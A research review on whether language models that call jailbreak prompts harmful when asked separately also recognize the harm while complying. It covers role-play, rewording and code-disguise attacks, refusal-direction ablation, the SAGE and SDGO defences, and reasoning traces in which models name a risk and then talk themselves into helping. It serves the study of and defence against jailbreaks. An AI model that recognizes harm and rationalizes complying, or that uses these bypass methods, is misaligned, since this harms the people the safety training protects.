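# Whether a language model's harm judgments made outside a jailbreak carry over into it

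## The question and the concepts it needs

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak, or attack, is a prompt or conversation designed to make a model comply anyway. In role-play, an old method, the attacker tells the model to play a character who has no rules, then puts the request to that character. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a puzzle with a role-play prompt that hides a request for shoplifting advice. The model takes on the character and gives the advice when it receives the prompt as an ordinary message. Asked in a new conversation whether the same prompt is harmful, the model answers that it is, because it asks for help with theft.

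A model that calls a request harmful in a new conversation may have already judged it harmful while helping with it in the old one, or may have formed that judgment only when somebody asked. Similarly, a person who signs a contract late at night can call one of its clauses outrageous the next morning without having noticed the clause when she signed. Ding and colleagues conclude in their title that the model knew the request was harmful and helped anyway. They found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, labelled 84% of one set of attacks harmful and withstood only 8% of them, but these figures don't show that the model judged the attacks harmful while it was responding to them.

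The missing quantity, which this report calls carry-over, is the share of the items a model judges harmful in a separate context that it also recognizes as harmful inside the attack. Carry-over for Qwen2.5-7B could be close to zero or close to 100%, and the 84% and the 8% would be the same either way.

### Three judgments

A little notation helps here. Write *x* for the plain request, meaning the harmful request on its own, and *W* for the wrapper, the text that an attack puts around it, such as a persona, a scenario and output rules. The attack is then *W(x)*. Write *Q* for a fresh conversation in which an experimenter presents some text and asks whether it is harmful. Someone who claims that a model "can tell this is harmful" may have any of these in mind:

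- The plain-request judgment is the model's answer to *Q(x)*. The model sees the request and no attack.
- The quoted-attack judgment is its answer to *Q(W(x))*. The model sees the whole attack, as an object to classify.
- In-attack recognition is evidence that the model registers the harm while it processes or answers *W(x)* itself.

We learn the least about an attack from the model's judgment of the plain request. That judgment shows that the model can classify the request when it appears without a jailbreak, which the attacker already assumed when writing one.

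In the quoted-attack judgment, the model reads the same words that it read under attack, which seems to make this a much better test but also means the judgment is only partly outside the attack. The persona and output rules can still distort the answer in either direction. The model may follow the quoted instructions instead of classifying them, or miss a request that the wrapper disguises. It may also answer "harmful" because the wrapper looks like a jailbreak, whatever the request inside. Persona prompts have circulated publicly for years, and a judge that flags every one of them will score perfectly on a test set that contains only attacks.

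Comparing two rates shows whether a judge can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The hit rate is the share of harmful items that the judge labels harmful, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it labels harmful. Suppose a judge flags 95 of 100 harmful requests in a persona wrapper, but also flags 90 of 100 harmless requests in the same wrapper. Its hit rate is high, but it barely distinguishes between the two kinds of request. Testing for this problem requires a matched benign request, which is a harmless request with the same topic, form and wrapper as the harmful one. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote such counterparts by hand for requests from two standard test sets, so that each pair of prompts differs only in the request. The same check applies to every readout, meaning any way of finding out what a model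 registers, whether by asking it a question, reading its reasoning text or measuring its internal state.

The claim that a model "helped anyway" also needs care. Attack success rate is the share of attacks that get past a model's refusal, and researchers count it in different ways. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks by using a classifier to decide whether each answer shows a successful bypass. Ding and colleagues search each answer for stock refusal phrases, count an answer without one as a success, and separately have GPT-4o score the harm from 1 to 5. Their two measures can differ widely. After they cut one of the two parts of their own defence prompt, Gemma-2-9B answered 86% of the prompts from one code-based attack without a refusal phrase, yet its answers had an average harm score of 1.16, which is close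 to harmless. The phrase search therefore counted most of these attacks as successes, even though the model mostly hadn't helped.

### What context does to the computation

The format of a chat model's input gives a mechanical reason to expect the three judgments to differ. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a chat model, a chat template surrounds the user's message with fixed marker tokens that show where the message begins and ends and where the answer starts. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that removing the marker that closes the user's turn could make the model stop refusing the same prompt.

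The model turns each token into a vector of numbers and updates that vector at each layer. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states. In the standard design, as Arditi and colleagues describe it, the activation of token *i* at one layer is a function of the activations of tokens 1 to *i* at the layer below. Each activation therefore depends only on its own token and the ones before it.

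That rule bears differently on different attacks, and three types recur in this literature.

In a role-play attack, much of the wrapper usually comes before the request, so the persona has already influenced the model's computation by the time the model processes the harmful words.

In a long-conversation attack, the attacker starts with innocent-looking messages and works toward the harmful request over several turns. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the Crescendo attack as its example. The whole conversation, including the model's own earlier answers, affects how the model processes the last message.

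An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, often gibberish to a human reader, chosen by a search procedure to make the model likely to begin its answer by complying. Because the attacker adds it after the request, it cannot change the activations on the request's own tokens. Measuring harm recognition on those tokens therefore gives the same result with or without the suffix, even if the attack works. The effect can only appear later, at the suffix itself, at the markers that open the answer, or in the answer.

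The instruction to classify a prompt is also part of the model's context. In the shoplifting example, this instruction is a question placed before the quoted prompt, so the model has already read it when it processes the attack. The model is doing a different task on the same text, and there is no general reason to expect its internal state to match the one it has when it responds to the attack directly.

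### Directions and probes

To compare such states, researchers need a way to read a property like harmfulness off a vector with thousands of entries. The simplest is a linear direction found by difference of means. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at a fixed layer and token position, average within each set, and subtract:

*v* = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

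Projecting a new activation onto *v* then scores how far the prompt lies toward the harmful side. Arditi and colleagues computed directions like this from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the template tokens that follow the user's message, and selected one direction per model. Erasing it from the activations made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. This is a refusal direction, which tracks whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues measured at the end of the user's instruction instead and found that a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the request is harmful, can differ from the refusal direction.

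A probe serves a similar purpose. It is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on labelled examples to predict a property from activations. Both directions and probes can fail when researchers fit them in one set of contexts and then use them in another.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe's scores can reverse when the preceding conversation changes. The group, at Google DeepMind, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions, with no earlier conversation in the context. When they preceded the questions with a short exchange announcing that it was opposite day, the probe's scores flipped, and it classed false answers as factual. A probe for ethical answers flipped as well. Adding opposite-day examples to the training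 data made the factuality probe more robust, but after a role-play conversation it still reversed on questions about that conversation's topic. An explicitly fictional story changed its scores much less. Neither probe measured the harmfulness of a request, so the result does not show that harm recognition flips under attack, but it does mean we can't assume that a probe's scores keep their meaning when the context changes.

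Ding and colleagues compared judgments of harmfulness more directly. They recorded the final-layer activation at the last token of 100 harmless prompts, 100 plain harmful requests and 100 jailbreak prompts, then reduced the vectors to two dimensions for plotting. A straight line separated the harmless prompts from the plain harmful requests. The jailbreak prompts had shifted from the harmful side toward the harmless side, and adding an instruction to check for harm shifted them back, in all three models. The group also deleted tokens to see which ones most affected the output. In Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, about a third of the harmful request's words were among the fifteen most influential tokens when the model had the checking instruction, compared with about a sixth when it simply answered. The gap was smaller in Llama-3.1, at 30% compared with 21%.

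This fits poorly with a title about acting on what you know. If the instruction to check restores the harm signal, then the signal was weak or missing while the model was complying, and the separate judgment did not carry over. However, I would not treat the plot as conclusive, because it uses the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model will refuse. The jailbreak prompts may have drifted because the model was no longer about to refuse them, while still registering the harm at an earlier position. An instruction full of safety vocabulary might also shift any prompt toward the harmful side, which could be tested by adding the same instruction to harmless prompts.

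Asking the model the question during the attack does not fully solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues concede that asking may itself alter the state they want to measure, for instance by changing the role the model is playing.

### Two explanations of a successful attack

There are two competing explanations for a successful attack. The wrapper may change the computation so much that the model no longer registers the request as harmful and helps as it would with anything else. Alternatively, the model may still register the harm and help anyway, which is a recognize-but-comply gap. The usual conclusion about the shoplifting example is correct only if the second explanation holds.

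*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways. Under competing objectives, a model's training to follow instructions works against its training to be safe. Under mismatched generalization, the model can understand an input, such as an encoded message, that its safety training did not cover. These earlier categories correspond only loosely to surviving and lost recognition, respectively, because they describe how training leaves an opening for attack, which does not determine what the model registers when an attacker uses it. A model might well decode a message, register that it asks for something harmful, and still not refuse because it never learned to refuse in that format.

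Different attacks may also need different explanations. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B on successful attacks. When the attack used a persona prompt, the harmfulness signal stayed and the refusal signal fell. When another model had reworded the request to look innocent, the harmfulness signal fell. When the request was disguised as code, both signals fell. The persona result suggests that "it knew and helped anyway" may be roughly right for an attack like the one in the shoplifting example, though the model's answer in a fresh conversation would not show this.

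The choice of remedy depends on which explanation holds. If recognition survives, the defender has a usable signal and needs something that acts on it. Zhao and colleagues propose a guard that reads the model's own harmfulness signal and steps in when it is high. That guard won't work if recognition is lost. The defender then has to restore recognition by making the model check each request before answering, as Ding and colleagues do, or give the job to a separate classifier. Chua and colleagues designed a defence that trains the harmfulness and refusal signals to rise together. They reasoned that linking the signals at the prompt would not be enough, because some attacks leave no harmfulness signal there. They therefore trained the same link into the first 32 tokens of the answer, where they had found that the signal can return once the model begins to write the harmful text.

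## Asking the model about the attack in a separate conversation

Researchers first had models check text for harm to block attacks. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) let a model write its reply and then asked it whether the reply was harmful. The subtitle, "By Self Examination, LLMs Know They Are Being Tricked", presents the later judgment as evidence of what the model knew during the attack. The check gives that claim little support because the model judges only the reply, and a harmful reply usually spells out the harm even if the prompt disguised the request.

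Ding and colleagues asked about the prompt instead, so they tested the quoted-attack judgment. Their paper is mainly about a defence called SAGE (Self-Aware Guard Enhancement), which instructs the model to check each request before answering it. The measurement that produced the 84% and 8% figures motivated that defence.

### The SAGE measurement

The group tested five open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 500 prompts made with ReNeLLM, an attack that rewords a harmful request and places it inside an ordinary-looking writing or coding task. Each model received every prompt both as a normal message and inside a question asking whether the prompt was harmful. The group then asked GPT the same question about the models' replies to the normal messages.

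The question came from the group's earlier paper on ReNeLLM. In a follow-up, *SDGO*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on seven models, this time including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and printed the wording they used. The model must say whether the text contains "any potentially negative, dangerous, unethical, illegal, or harmful content", and it may answer only "Harmful" or "Harmless". Almost every model again flagged many prompts that it then answered harmfully.

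The SAGE paper gives results for each prompt on its five models. In the table below, "flagged" means the model called the prompt harmful in the separate conversation. The fourth column shows what a reader could work out from the two totals alone.

| Model | Flagged | Safe reply to the attack | Flagged but answered harmfully: range implied by the totals | Flagged but answered harmfully: measured |
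|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 14–47% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57–65% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 76–84% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62–63% | 62.6% |

### What the totals can establish

The range follows from a simple rule about overlapping groups. If a model flags a share *F* of the prompts and answers a share *C* of them harmfully, then the share in both groups must satisfy

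*F* + *C* − 100% ≤ overlap ≤ the smaller of *F* and *C*

and the overlap can't fall below zero. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 84% and answered 92% harmfully. The two groups add up to 176%, so at least 76% of the prompts belong to both, and no more than 84% can. The prompt-by-prompt count puts the figure at 78.6%, or 393 of the 500.

So the mismatch between answer and behaviour occurs on individual prompts, with a model flagging a prompt and still falling for it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the totals alone would have left this much less clear, since they are consistent with an overlap of anywhere from 14% to 47%.

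Carry-over depends on whether the model recognized the harm in each prompt while it was answering, which Ding and colleagues did not measure. Their counts give at most a lower limit, and only on the generous assumption that every safe reply came from recognizing the harm. Qwen2.5-7B gave safe replies to 27 of the 420 prompts that it had flagged, so carry-over would be at least 6%. It could be as high as 100% if the model also recognized the harm in the other 393 and helped anyway. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 60% for Llama-3.1-8B. These minimums are uncertain because a model can also produce a safe reply by misunderstanding the task.

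If the separate judgment reflects something that also operates during the attack, a model should give safe replies more often to the prompts it flagged than to the ones it didn't. Llama-3.1-8B did, replying safely to 60% of flagged prompts and 38% of unflagged ones. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 38% and 7%. Qwen2.5-7B showed the reverse, at 6% and 14%, though the second figure is based on only 80 prompts. The other two models flagged nearly everything, leaving too few unflagged prompts for a comparison.

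Carry-over would produce the pattern in the Llama models, but a more ordinary explanation is that the 500 prompts probably vary in how well they disguise the request. A poorly disguised prompt is easier both to flag and to refuse, even if nothing carries over from one conversation to the other.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, as when Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 63 prompts that it had called harmless. In *SDGO*, where Ding and colleagues combined four attacks, the same model flagged the prompt but answered harmfully in 21% of cases, and failed to flag the prompt but answered safely in 15%. Some of those safe replies may be refusals, which would mean the model recognized a problem during the attack that it did not report when asked separately. The separate judgment is therefore not an upper limit on what a model recognizes under attack.

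### How stable the figures are

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers count harmful replies. In the SAGE paper's main experiments, which used a smaller set of requests, the researchers searched for refusal phrases. They found none in Gemma-2's replies to ReNeLLM and some in only 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's. In the table above, 37% and 53% of the same models' replies are counted as safe. GPT-4o gave the Llama replies in the main experiments an average harm score of 4.50 out of 5. If 53% of those replies had been safe, the safe ones would have had to average about 4.1 even if all the others scored 5, so the two evaluations must differ in their prompts or in what they count as harmful.

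The paper's other headline example has a larger problem. Ding and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B flagged 100% of the prompts from DeepInception, an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction, but withstood only 34% of them. Their phrase search gives a roughly consistent attack success rate of 70%. Yet *SDGO*, a later paper by Ding and colleagues, reports a success rate of 2% against the same model, as judged by GPT-4o on 120 requests, which leaves almost no gap between flagging the prompts and withstanding them. Switching from phrase search to a model judge doesn't easily explain the drop, because GPT-4o had given the earlier replies an average harm score of 3.68.

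Qwen2.5-7B's results vary less, so it is a more reliable example to cite. It withstood 8% of ReNeLLM prompts in the first comparison, none according to the phrase search, and 7% in *SDGO*.

Using a model as the judge adds some error. *Style Over Substance* (2026) tested whether verdicts change when a reply's presentation changes but its content doesn't. Framing the reply as course material changed 10–15% of the verdicts that Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, had originally got right. No change in presentation altered more than 1.2% of the verdicts of another classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Jailbroken replies are often presented as something else, such as a story or a lesson, so the choice of judge can change the measured gap.

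### How the question changes the model's state

Ding and colleagues attribute the gap to the model being in a different internal state when it classifies. They say the model is "confused or disoriented" about which requests are harmful while it answers the attack, and that the instruction to classify corrects this. As evidence, they report that hidden states shifted back toward the harmful side and that the fraction of the harmful request's words that ranked among the most influential tokens rose from 0.16 to 0.33 in Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

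If that explanation is right, the model's answer in the separate conversation describes a state that the question helped create, so it doesn't report the model's state during the attack.

The measurements may not show even this much, because the instruction used in them seems to have included more than a question. Ding and colleagues list the most influential tokens for two examples. Besides words from the harmful requests, the lists include "cannot", "assist", "because" and "explanation", which all come from the sentence that the full SAGE prompt gives the model for refusals. So the comparison was probably between a model answering an attack and a model instructed to refuse harmful requests in set words.

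The word measurement tracks influence on the output, so it depends on whether the model refuses or complies. A refusal that gives its reason has to mention theft or hacking, so deleting those words from the prompt changes it a lot. A reply that fills in a template depends more on the words describing the template. The fraction could therefore double because the model switched from complying to refusing, regardless of how it had represented the harm beforehand. The hidden states, taken at the last token, may also reflect the coming refusal.

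Earlier work gives a reason for caution. Ding and colleagues borrowed their hidden-state method from *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which examined why safety prompts work. These are short texts, placed before a user's message, that tell a model to behave safely. They might help the model recognize harmful requests or just make it more likely to refuse. To find out, the group wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless "how to" questions, matched for verb and length, and gave them to eight small chat models with and without three safety prompts.

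The models' hidden states already separated harmful from harmless questions without a safety prompt. Adding a safety prompt did not noticeably improve the separation, but it moved the hidden states for both kinds of question in similar directions, toward refusal. With Llama-2's official safety prompt, that model's refusals of harmless questions rose from 4% to 21%.

Zheng and colleagues used plain questions, so their result may not apply to disguised ones. But it shows that a safety instruction can push a model's hidden states toward those of harmful requests without helping the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The shift that Ding and colleagues observed in jailbreak prompts could be a general push of this kind, which would be little evidence of recognition, or it could mean that the question restored recognition that was missing during the attack. Neither explanation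 supports treating the model's answer as a record of what it registered while it was helping.

Part of the problem is that the SAGE prompt and the question printed in *SDGO* both come before the attack. An experimenter could leave the attack unchanged and put the question after it. The activations on the attack's tokens would then be the same as in the real attack, because later text can't change them, and the answer would have to draw on those activations. But the wrapper's instructions would still apply, so the model might answer in character.

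*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) uses a similar design to measure lying, comparing a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. It excludes pressure prompts that might change the model's belief, such as claims of new evidence. Jailbreak wrappers, by contrast, are often meant to change how the model interprets a request.

### Other reasons a model might answer "harmful"

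The wording of a classification question can make one answer more likely. *SDGO* asks the model whether a text contains any of five kinds of bad content, even potentially. A crime novel or a history lesson about a massacre would qualify. A model could judge that a prompt contains something potentially negative and also that it is fine to answer, without contradicting itself. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from applying one standard for noticing unpleasant content and another for refusing to help.

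The form of the question also affects the answer. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families and asked, for each dilemma, both whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, tended to answer "no" to both. GPT-5.6-Luna had a less visible bias, a preference for the affirmative verdict that remained after Huang balanced the wording, the labels and the order of the options. Every configuration in the study had at least one such bias.

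These biases do not all favour the answer "harmful". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that putting a question in yes/no form changed models' answers in English, German and Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly toward yes and others strongly toward no. The effect is also likely to be smaller for a blatant request than for a moral dilemma, where the model may be close to undecided. It matters most for well-disguised attacks, the kind at issue here. One remedy is to let the model give its judgment in its own words and have a second model record the verdict. When Huang did this, recording models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the statements they both scored.

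A more basic gap in the SAGE measurement is that all 500 prompts were harmful, so Qwen2.5-72B could have scored 100% by flagging anything in such a wrapper. Ding and colleagues did test their defence on harmless exam questions from MMLU, a broad benchmark, and scores fell by only one to three percentage points in the three small models they tested. But those questions had no wrapper, so the results don't show whether a model would flag a harmless request inside one.

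The same experiments show that false alarms are a practical concern. When Ding and colleagues ran the *LLM Self Defense* check as a comparison, Gemma-2's MMLU score dropped from 69% to 50% and GPT-4o's from 90% to 74%. They suspect that the models were calling harmless exchanges harmful.

The right control, which runs harmless requests through the attack templates, is not hard to build. *BreakFun* (2025) did this with harmless and borderline tasks to rule out the possibility that its check flags everything. In *SDGO*, Ding and colleagues also had harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, which they used as part of their training data, but they do not report how often the models flagged them.

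An instruction about safety can raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. The prompts changed how readily the models refused much more than how well they distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones. All 13 refused more readily when instructed to refuse unsafe requests than when instructed to answer directly. The study counted refusals, not harm labels, but asking a model to look for harm may well have the same effect.

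A question about harm can also look like a safety test, and a model may answer more cautiously when a prompt looks like one.

### What separate questioning does establish

Asking a model about an attack in a separate conversation can show that it is able to recognize the attack, as long as the test includes harmless requests in the same wrapper to control for false alarms. If the model reliably tells the harmful requests from the harmless ones, the attack's success can't be explained by a disguise that the model could never see through.

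Whether a model recognizes an attack in a separate conversation depends on the type of attack. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a second copy of each of eleven models, including GPT-5, screen the prompts sent to the first. On average, the copies caught nearly all prompts of some attack types but let through most prompts of others. For attacks that pass such a screen, there may be no separate judgment of harm to carry over.

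Models can also use this ability when told to. The full SAGE prompt cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 74% to 5% in Gemma-2, from 67% to 1% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 57% to 1% in Llama-3.1-8B. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ordinary tasks, such as translation, using harmful text. Explicitly telling the models to run a safety check substantially reduced harmful responses there too.

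*SDGO* goes further and trains the model on its own judgments. The model answers an attack, then labels both the request and its reply. If it labeled the request harmful, it receives a reward of 1 for a safe reply and −1 for a harmful one. Across four attacks, this training lowered the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 81% to 0%. On two kinds of attack not included in the training, the rate fell from 32% to 4% and from 20% to 0%. The separate judgments were accurate enough to train the model, whether or not they reflect its state under attack.

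A model that has judged a request might still not act on the judgment. The SAGE prompt has two parts. The first tells the model to analyse the request for harm, including harm hidden inside an innocent-looking task. The second tells it to refuse if it detects anything harmful and to help otherwise. Ding and colleagues removed each part in turn and tested the other on ReNeLLM and a code-based attack. The table shows the average share of replies without a refusal phrase, with the average harm score in brackets.

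| Instructions given | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% (4.45) | 100% (4.78) | 95% (4.55) |
| Analysis only | 87% (2.05) | 58% (2.48) | 15% (1.72) |
| Reply rule only | 84% (3.58) | 28% (2.01) | 35% (2.12) |
| Both | 0% (1.00) | 0% (1.05) | 2% (1.13) |

The instruction to analyse was nearly enough for Llama-3.1-8B, but not for Gemma-2 or Qwen2.5-7B. The harm scores show that the failures are real, though the phrase search makes them look worse than they are. With the analysis instruction alone, Gemma-2's replies to ReNeLLM still averaged 2.94 for harm, and Qwen2.5-7B's replies to the code-based attack averaged 2.98. The reply rule helped Qwen2.5-7B more than the analysis did, which suggests that it often needed instructions on how to respond to harm more than instructions to look for it.

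*SDGO* also found that training a model to classify harmful prompts hardly changed how it behaved under attack. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,520 classification examples, with answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The overall attack success rate fell from 51% to 46%. It fell for ReNeLLM but rose from 72% to 80% for the code-based attack.

Both results are equally consistent with a model that recognizes harm during an attack but helps anyway and a model that recognizes harm only when doing a classification task. In the SAGE experiment, the analysis instruction and the attack were in the same conversation, so the model could state its judgment before answering. But Ding and colleagues counted only refusals and harm scores. They did not report how often a model that went on to help had first called the request harmful, so in the failures under "analysis only", the model may have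 missed the harm, or it may have identified the harm and helped anyway.

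## What the model says while it is under attack

Ding and colleagues left open whether the models that failed under SAGE's analysis instruction had called the request harmful before they helped. With reasoning models, such a statement can appear in the reasoning trace, which the model writes before it answers. Under attack, the model writes the trace with the whole jailbreak wrapper in context, so if it writes there that the request is illegal, it has said so inside the attack without an experimenter asking. For models without visible traces, an experimenter can ask about harm in the same conversation.

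### Villains who name the risk

*Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) used traces to study role-play attacks. Its 80 fictional characters came from a role-play benchmark introduced in *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). They fall into four moral levels of 20 each: paragons such as Superman, flawed but good characters such as Sherlock Holmes, egoists such as Jack Sparrow, and villains such as Voldemort. Each character got five suitable harmful tasks from a pool of 60, making 400 cases. A language model then rewrote each task as a scene for its character. Eight models received the tasks in three forms: alone, with the persona added, and as the full scene.

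GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply complied and, for the four models with visible reasoning, whether the trace identified the request as harmful, illegal or against policy. It also looked for patterns of moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people excuse their own harmful acts. Two of the researchers labelled 200 samples by hand and agreed closely with GPT-4o-mini on compliance (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and on the disengagement patterns (97%). The paper reports no such check for the label that matters most here, whether the trace identified the risk.

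The table shows the results for the villain scenes. Qin and colleagues report only totals, so the last column uses the overlap rule from the previous section to calculate what share of the compliant responses could have stated a risk.

| Model | Complied with the task alone | Complied in the villain scene | Trace states the risk | Compliances whose trace states the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 46% | 84% | 64% | 57–76% |
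| Qwen3-32b | 58% | 86% | 66% | 60–77% |
| Qwen3-8b | 49% | 73% | 54% | 38–74% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11% | 4% | 93% | 0–100% |

According to the paper's introduction, the trace justifies complying after identifying the harm in 92% of successful villain-level attacks. The totals rule this out for the three models that usually complied. For Qwen3-32b, the trace stated the risk in at most 66 of every 86 compliances (77%), assuming every trace that stated the risk led to compliance, and in at least 52 (60%), assuming every safe reply came with a stated risk. In the remaining 23% to 40% of compliances, the trace never identifies the request as harmful. The 92% matches a different figure in the appendix, the share of all Qwen3-32b's villain cases in which the judge found the main justification pattern, regardless of whether the trace stated the risk or the model complied.

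These ranges are accurate only if the compliance rates used to calculate them are. In a control experiment that swapped tasks between paragons and villains, Qwen3-32b complied in only 59% of cases when villains kept their own tasks. Qin and colleagues warn against merging that experiment with the main results, but they don't explain the 27-percentage-point gap in compliance between the two. At 59% compliance, the range for Qwen3-32b would widen to 42–100%.

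The role-play also explains only part of the compliance. Without a persona or a scene, Qwen3-32b complied with 58% of the tasks overall and 60% of those matched to villains. Even these "direct" versions were not quite plain requests, because the tasks come from a collection of persuasion attacks, which use techniques such as appeals to authority. In many of the traces that name a risk and go on to help, the model might therefore have helped without the role-play. The paper doesn't report how often traces stated the risk without role-play, or at the other three moral levels. Those rates would show whether playing a villain makes a model less likely to mention harm. Role-play could raise or lower compliance, depending on the character. In the full scenes, Qwen3-32b complied in 16% of cases when it played a paragon.

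GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, stated the risk most often, at 93%, and complied least, in only about four of its villain cases. The 93% therefore doesn't make it the strongest example of a model recognizing a risk and complying anyway. Qin and colleagues note that it also stayed in character poorly, so it may have been refusing as itself before it adopted the role.

Qin and colleagues call the main justification pattern moral justification, and it appeared in 90% to 94% of villain cases for the other three models. Bandura used the term for presenting a harmful act as serving a higher purpose. The judge's instructions define it more loosely, as arguing that the model must comply to stay faithful to the character. Ordinary planning for a role could easily meet that definition. The pattern was also common when the model did not comply. Qwen3-8b showed it in 94% of cases and complied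 in 73%, so at least three-quarters of its safe replies followed a trace with the same justification. The pattern therefore can't explain much about why the other replies were harmful.

Qin and colleagues did not ask the models about the same items in a fresh conversation, so their data don't measure carry-over. They also ran no harmless requests in the same scenes, so their rates of stated risk can't be compared with a false-alarm rate.

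### Stated risk and harmful answer on the same prompt

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired each reasoning trace with its answer, so their figures directly measure the overlap between identifying a risk and answering unsafely. They gave reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a jailbreak data set. Qwen2.5-72B judged whether the opening part of each trace identified a risk, and Llama Guard judged whether the answer was safe. Nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed followed a trace that had identified the risk, and for DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7%. They call this self-jailbreak, because the model's reasoning identifies the risk and then justifies answering anyway.

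They also sorted the arguments by type. In 57% to 59% of self-jailbreaks, depending on the model, the argument in the trace was that adding a warning would be enough. In another 37% to 41%, it relied on a harmless reading of the user's purpose, such as education. Two human experts checked 200 samples, and their labels for whether a self-jailbreak had occurred correlated with the automated judge's at 0.83 and 0.85.

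The two arguments differ in whether the model still recognizes the harm when it answers. A model that attaches a warning still treats the content as risky, which makes these the clearest recognize-but-comply cases in this literature, although the model may also have decided that the request is acceptable with a caveat. If the model has instead reasoned its way to a harmless reading, it may no longer judge the request harmful by the end of the trace, even though it recognized the harm at the start.

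Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found signs of such a loss in a model's activations. They gave 313 plain requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no attack, to open models that had been further trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. Compliance rose from less than 5% before this training to between 60% and 95% after it, and the models often complied after assuming in their reasoning traces that the user was a researcher or a novelist.

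Yong and Bach computed a direction for perceived harmfulness in one of these models, s1.1-7B, and measured how far each sentence of the trace moved the activations along it. Across 102 hand-checked cases, a sentence that excused the request lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9 on average and raised a separate compliance score by 3.1. They then went back to that sentence and had the model rewrite it until it no longer made an excuse, and the new sentences barely moved either score. The model also refused more often when they pushed its activations back toward harmfulness after the excuse.

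Yong and Bach found the harmfulness direction by telling the model in advance which verdict to give on each prompt, "safe" or "unsafe", and comparing the resulting activations. The direction could therefore partly track the act of saying "unsafe" rather than harmfulness. Still, the rewriting experiment gives good reason not to treat a remark at the top of a trace as proof that the model registered the harm when it wrote its answer.

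The same study comes close to measuring carry-over, though for plain requests. When Yong and Bach appended a question about safety to each request, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. When the models answered normally, they also stated the harm in more than 85% of the traces where they excused a request. But traces with excuses accounted for only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers. The models therefore stated the harm in the traces for at least 17% to 51% of harmful answers, depending on the model. The paper gives no rate for harmful answers whose traces contained no excuse.

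*SAGE*'s unexplained failures may have had the same cause. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models that detected harmful intent almost perfectly when asked about it but often gave harmful answers. When the researchers instructed models to analyse the user's intent before answering, the models often solved the task even after explicitly recognizing the harm in their reasoning traces.

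In some other settings, models say less often that they recognise the harm. In tests modelled on a security incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found explicit reasoning about harm in 11% to 57% of the runs in which AI agents carried out an attack. This reasoning often appeared alongside claims that the targets were simulated.

### What silence in a trace means, and what a stated risk is worth

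A model can register harm without mentioning it in its reasoning trace. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful answers that the preceding trace gave no sign of. They ran seven reasoning models on two sets of safety prompts and labeled the safety of each trace and answer separately. Depending on the model and data set, 3% to 12% of all samples had a safe-looking trace and a harmful answer. The rate would be higher as a share of harmful answers alone.

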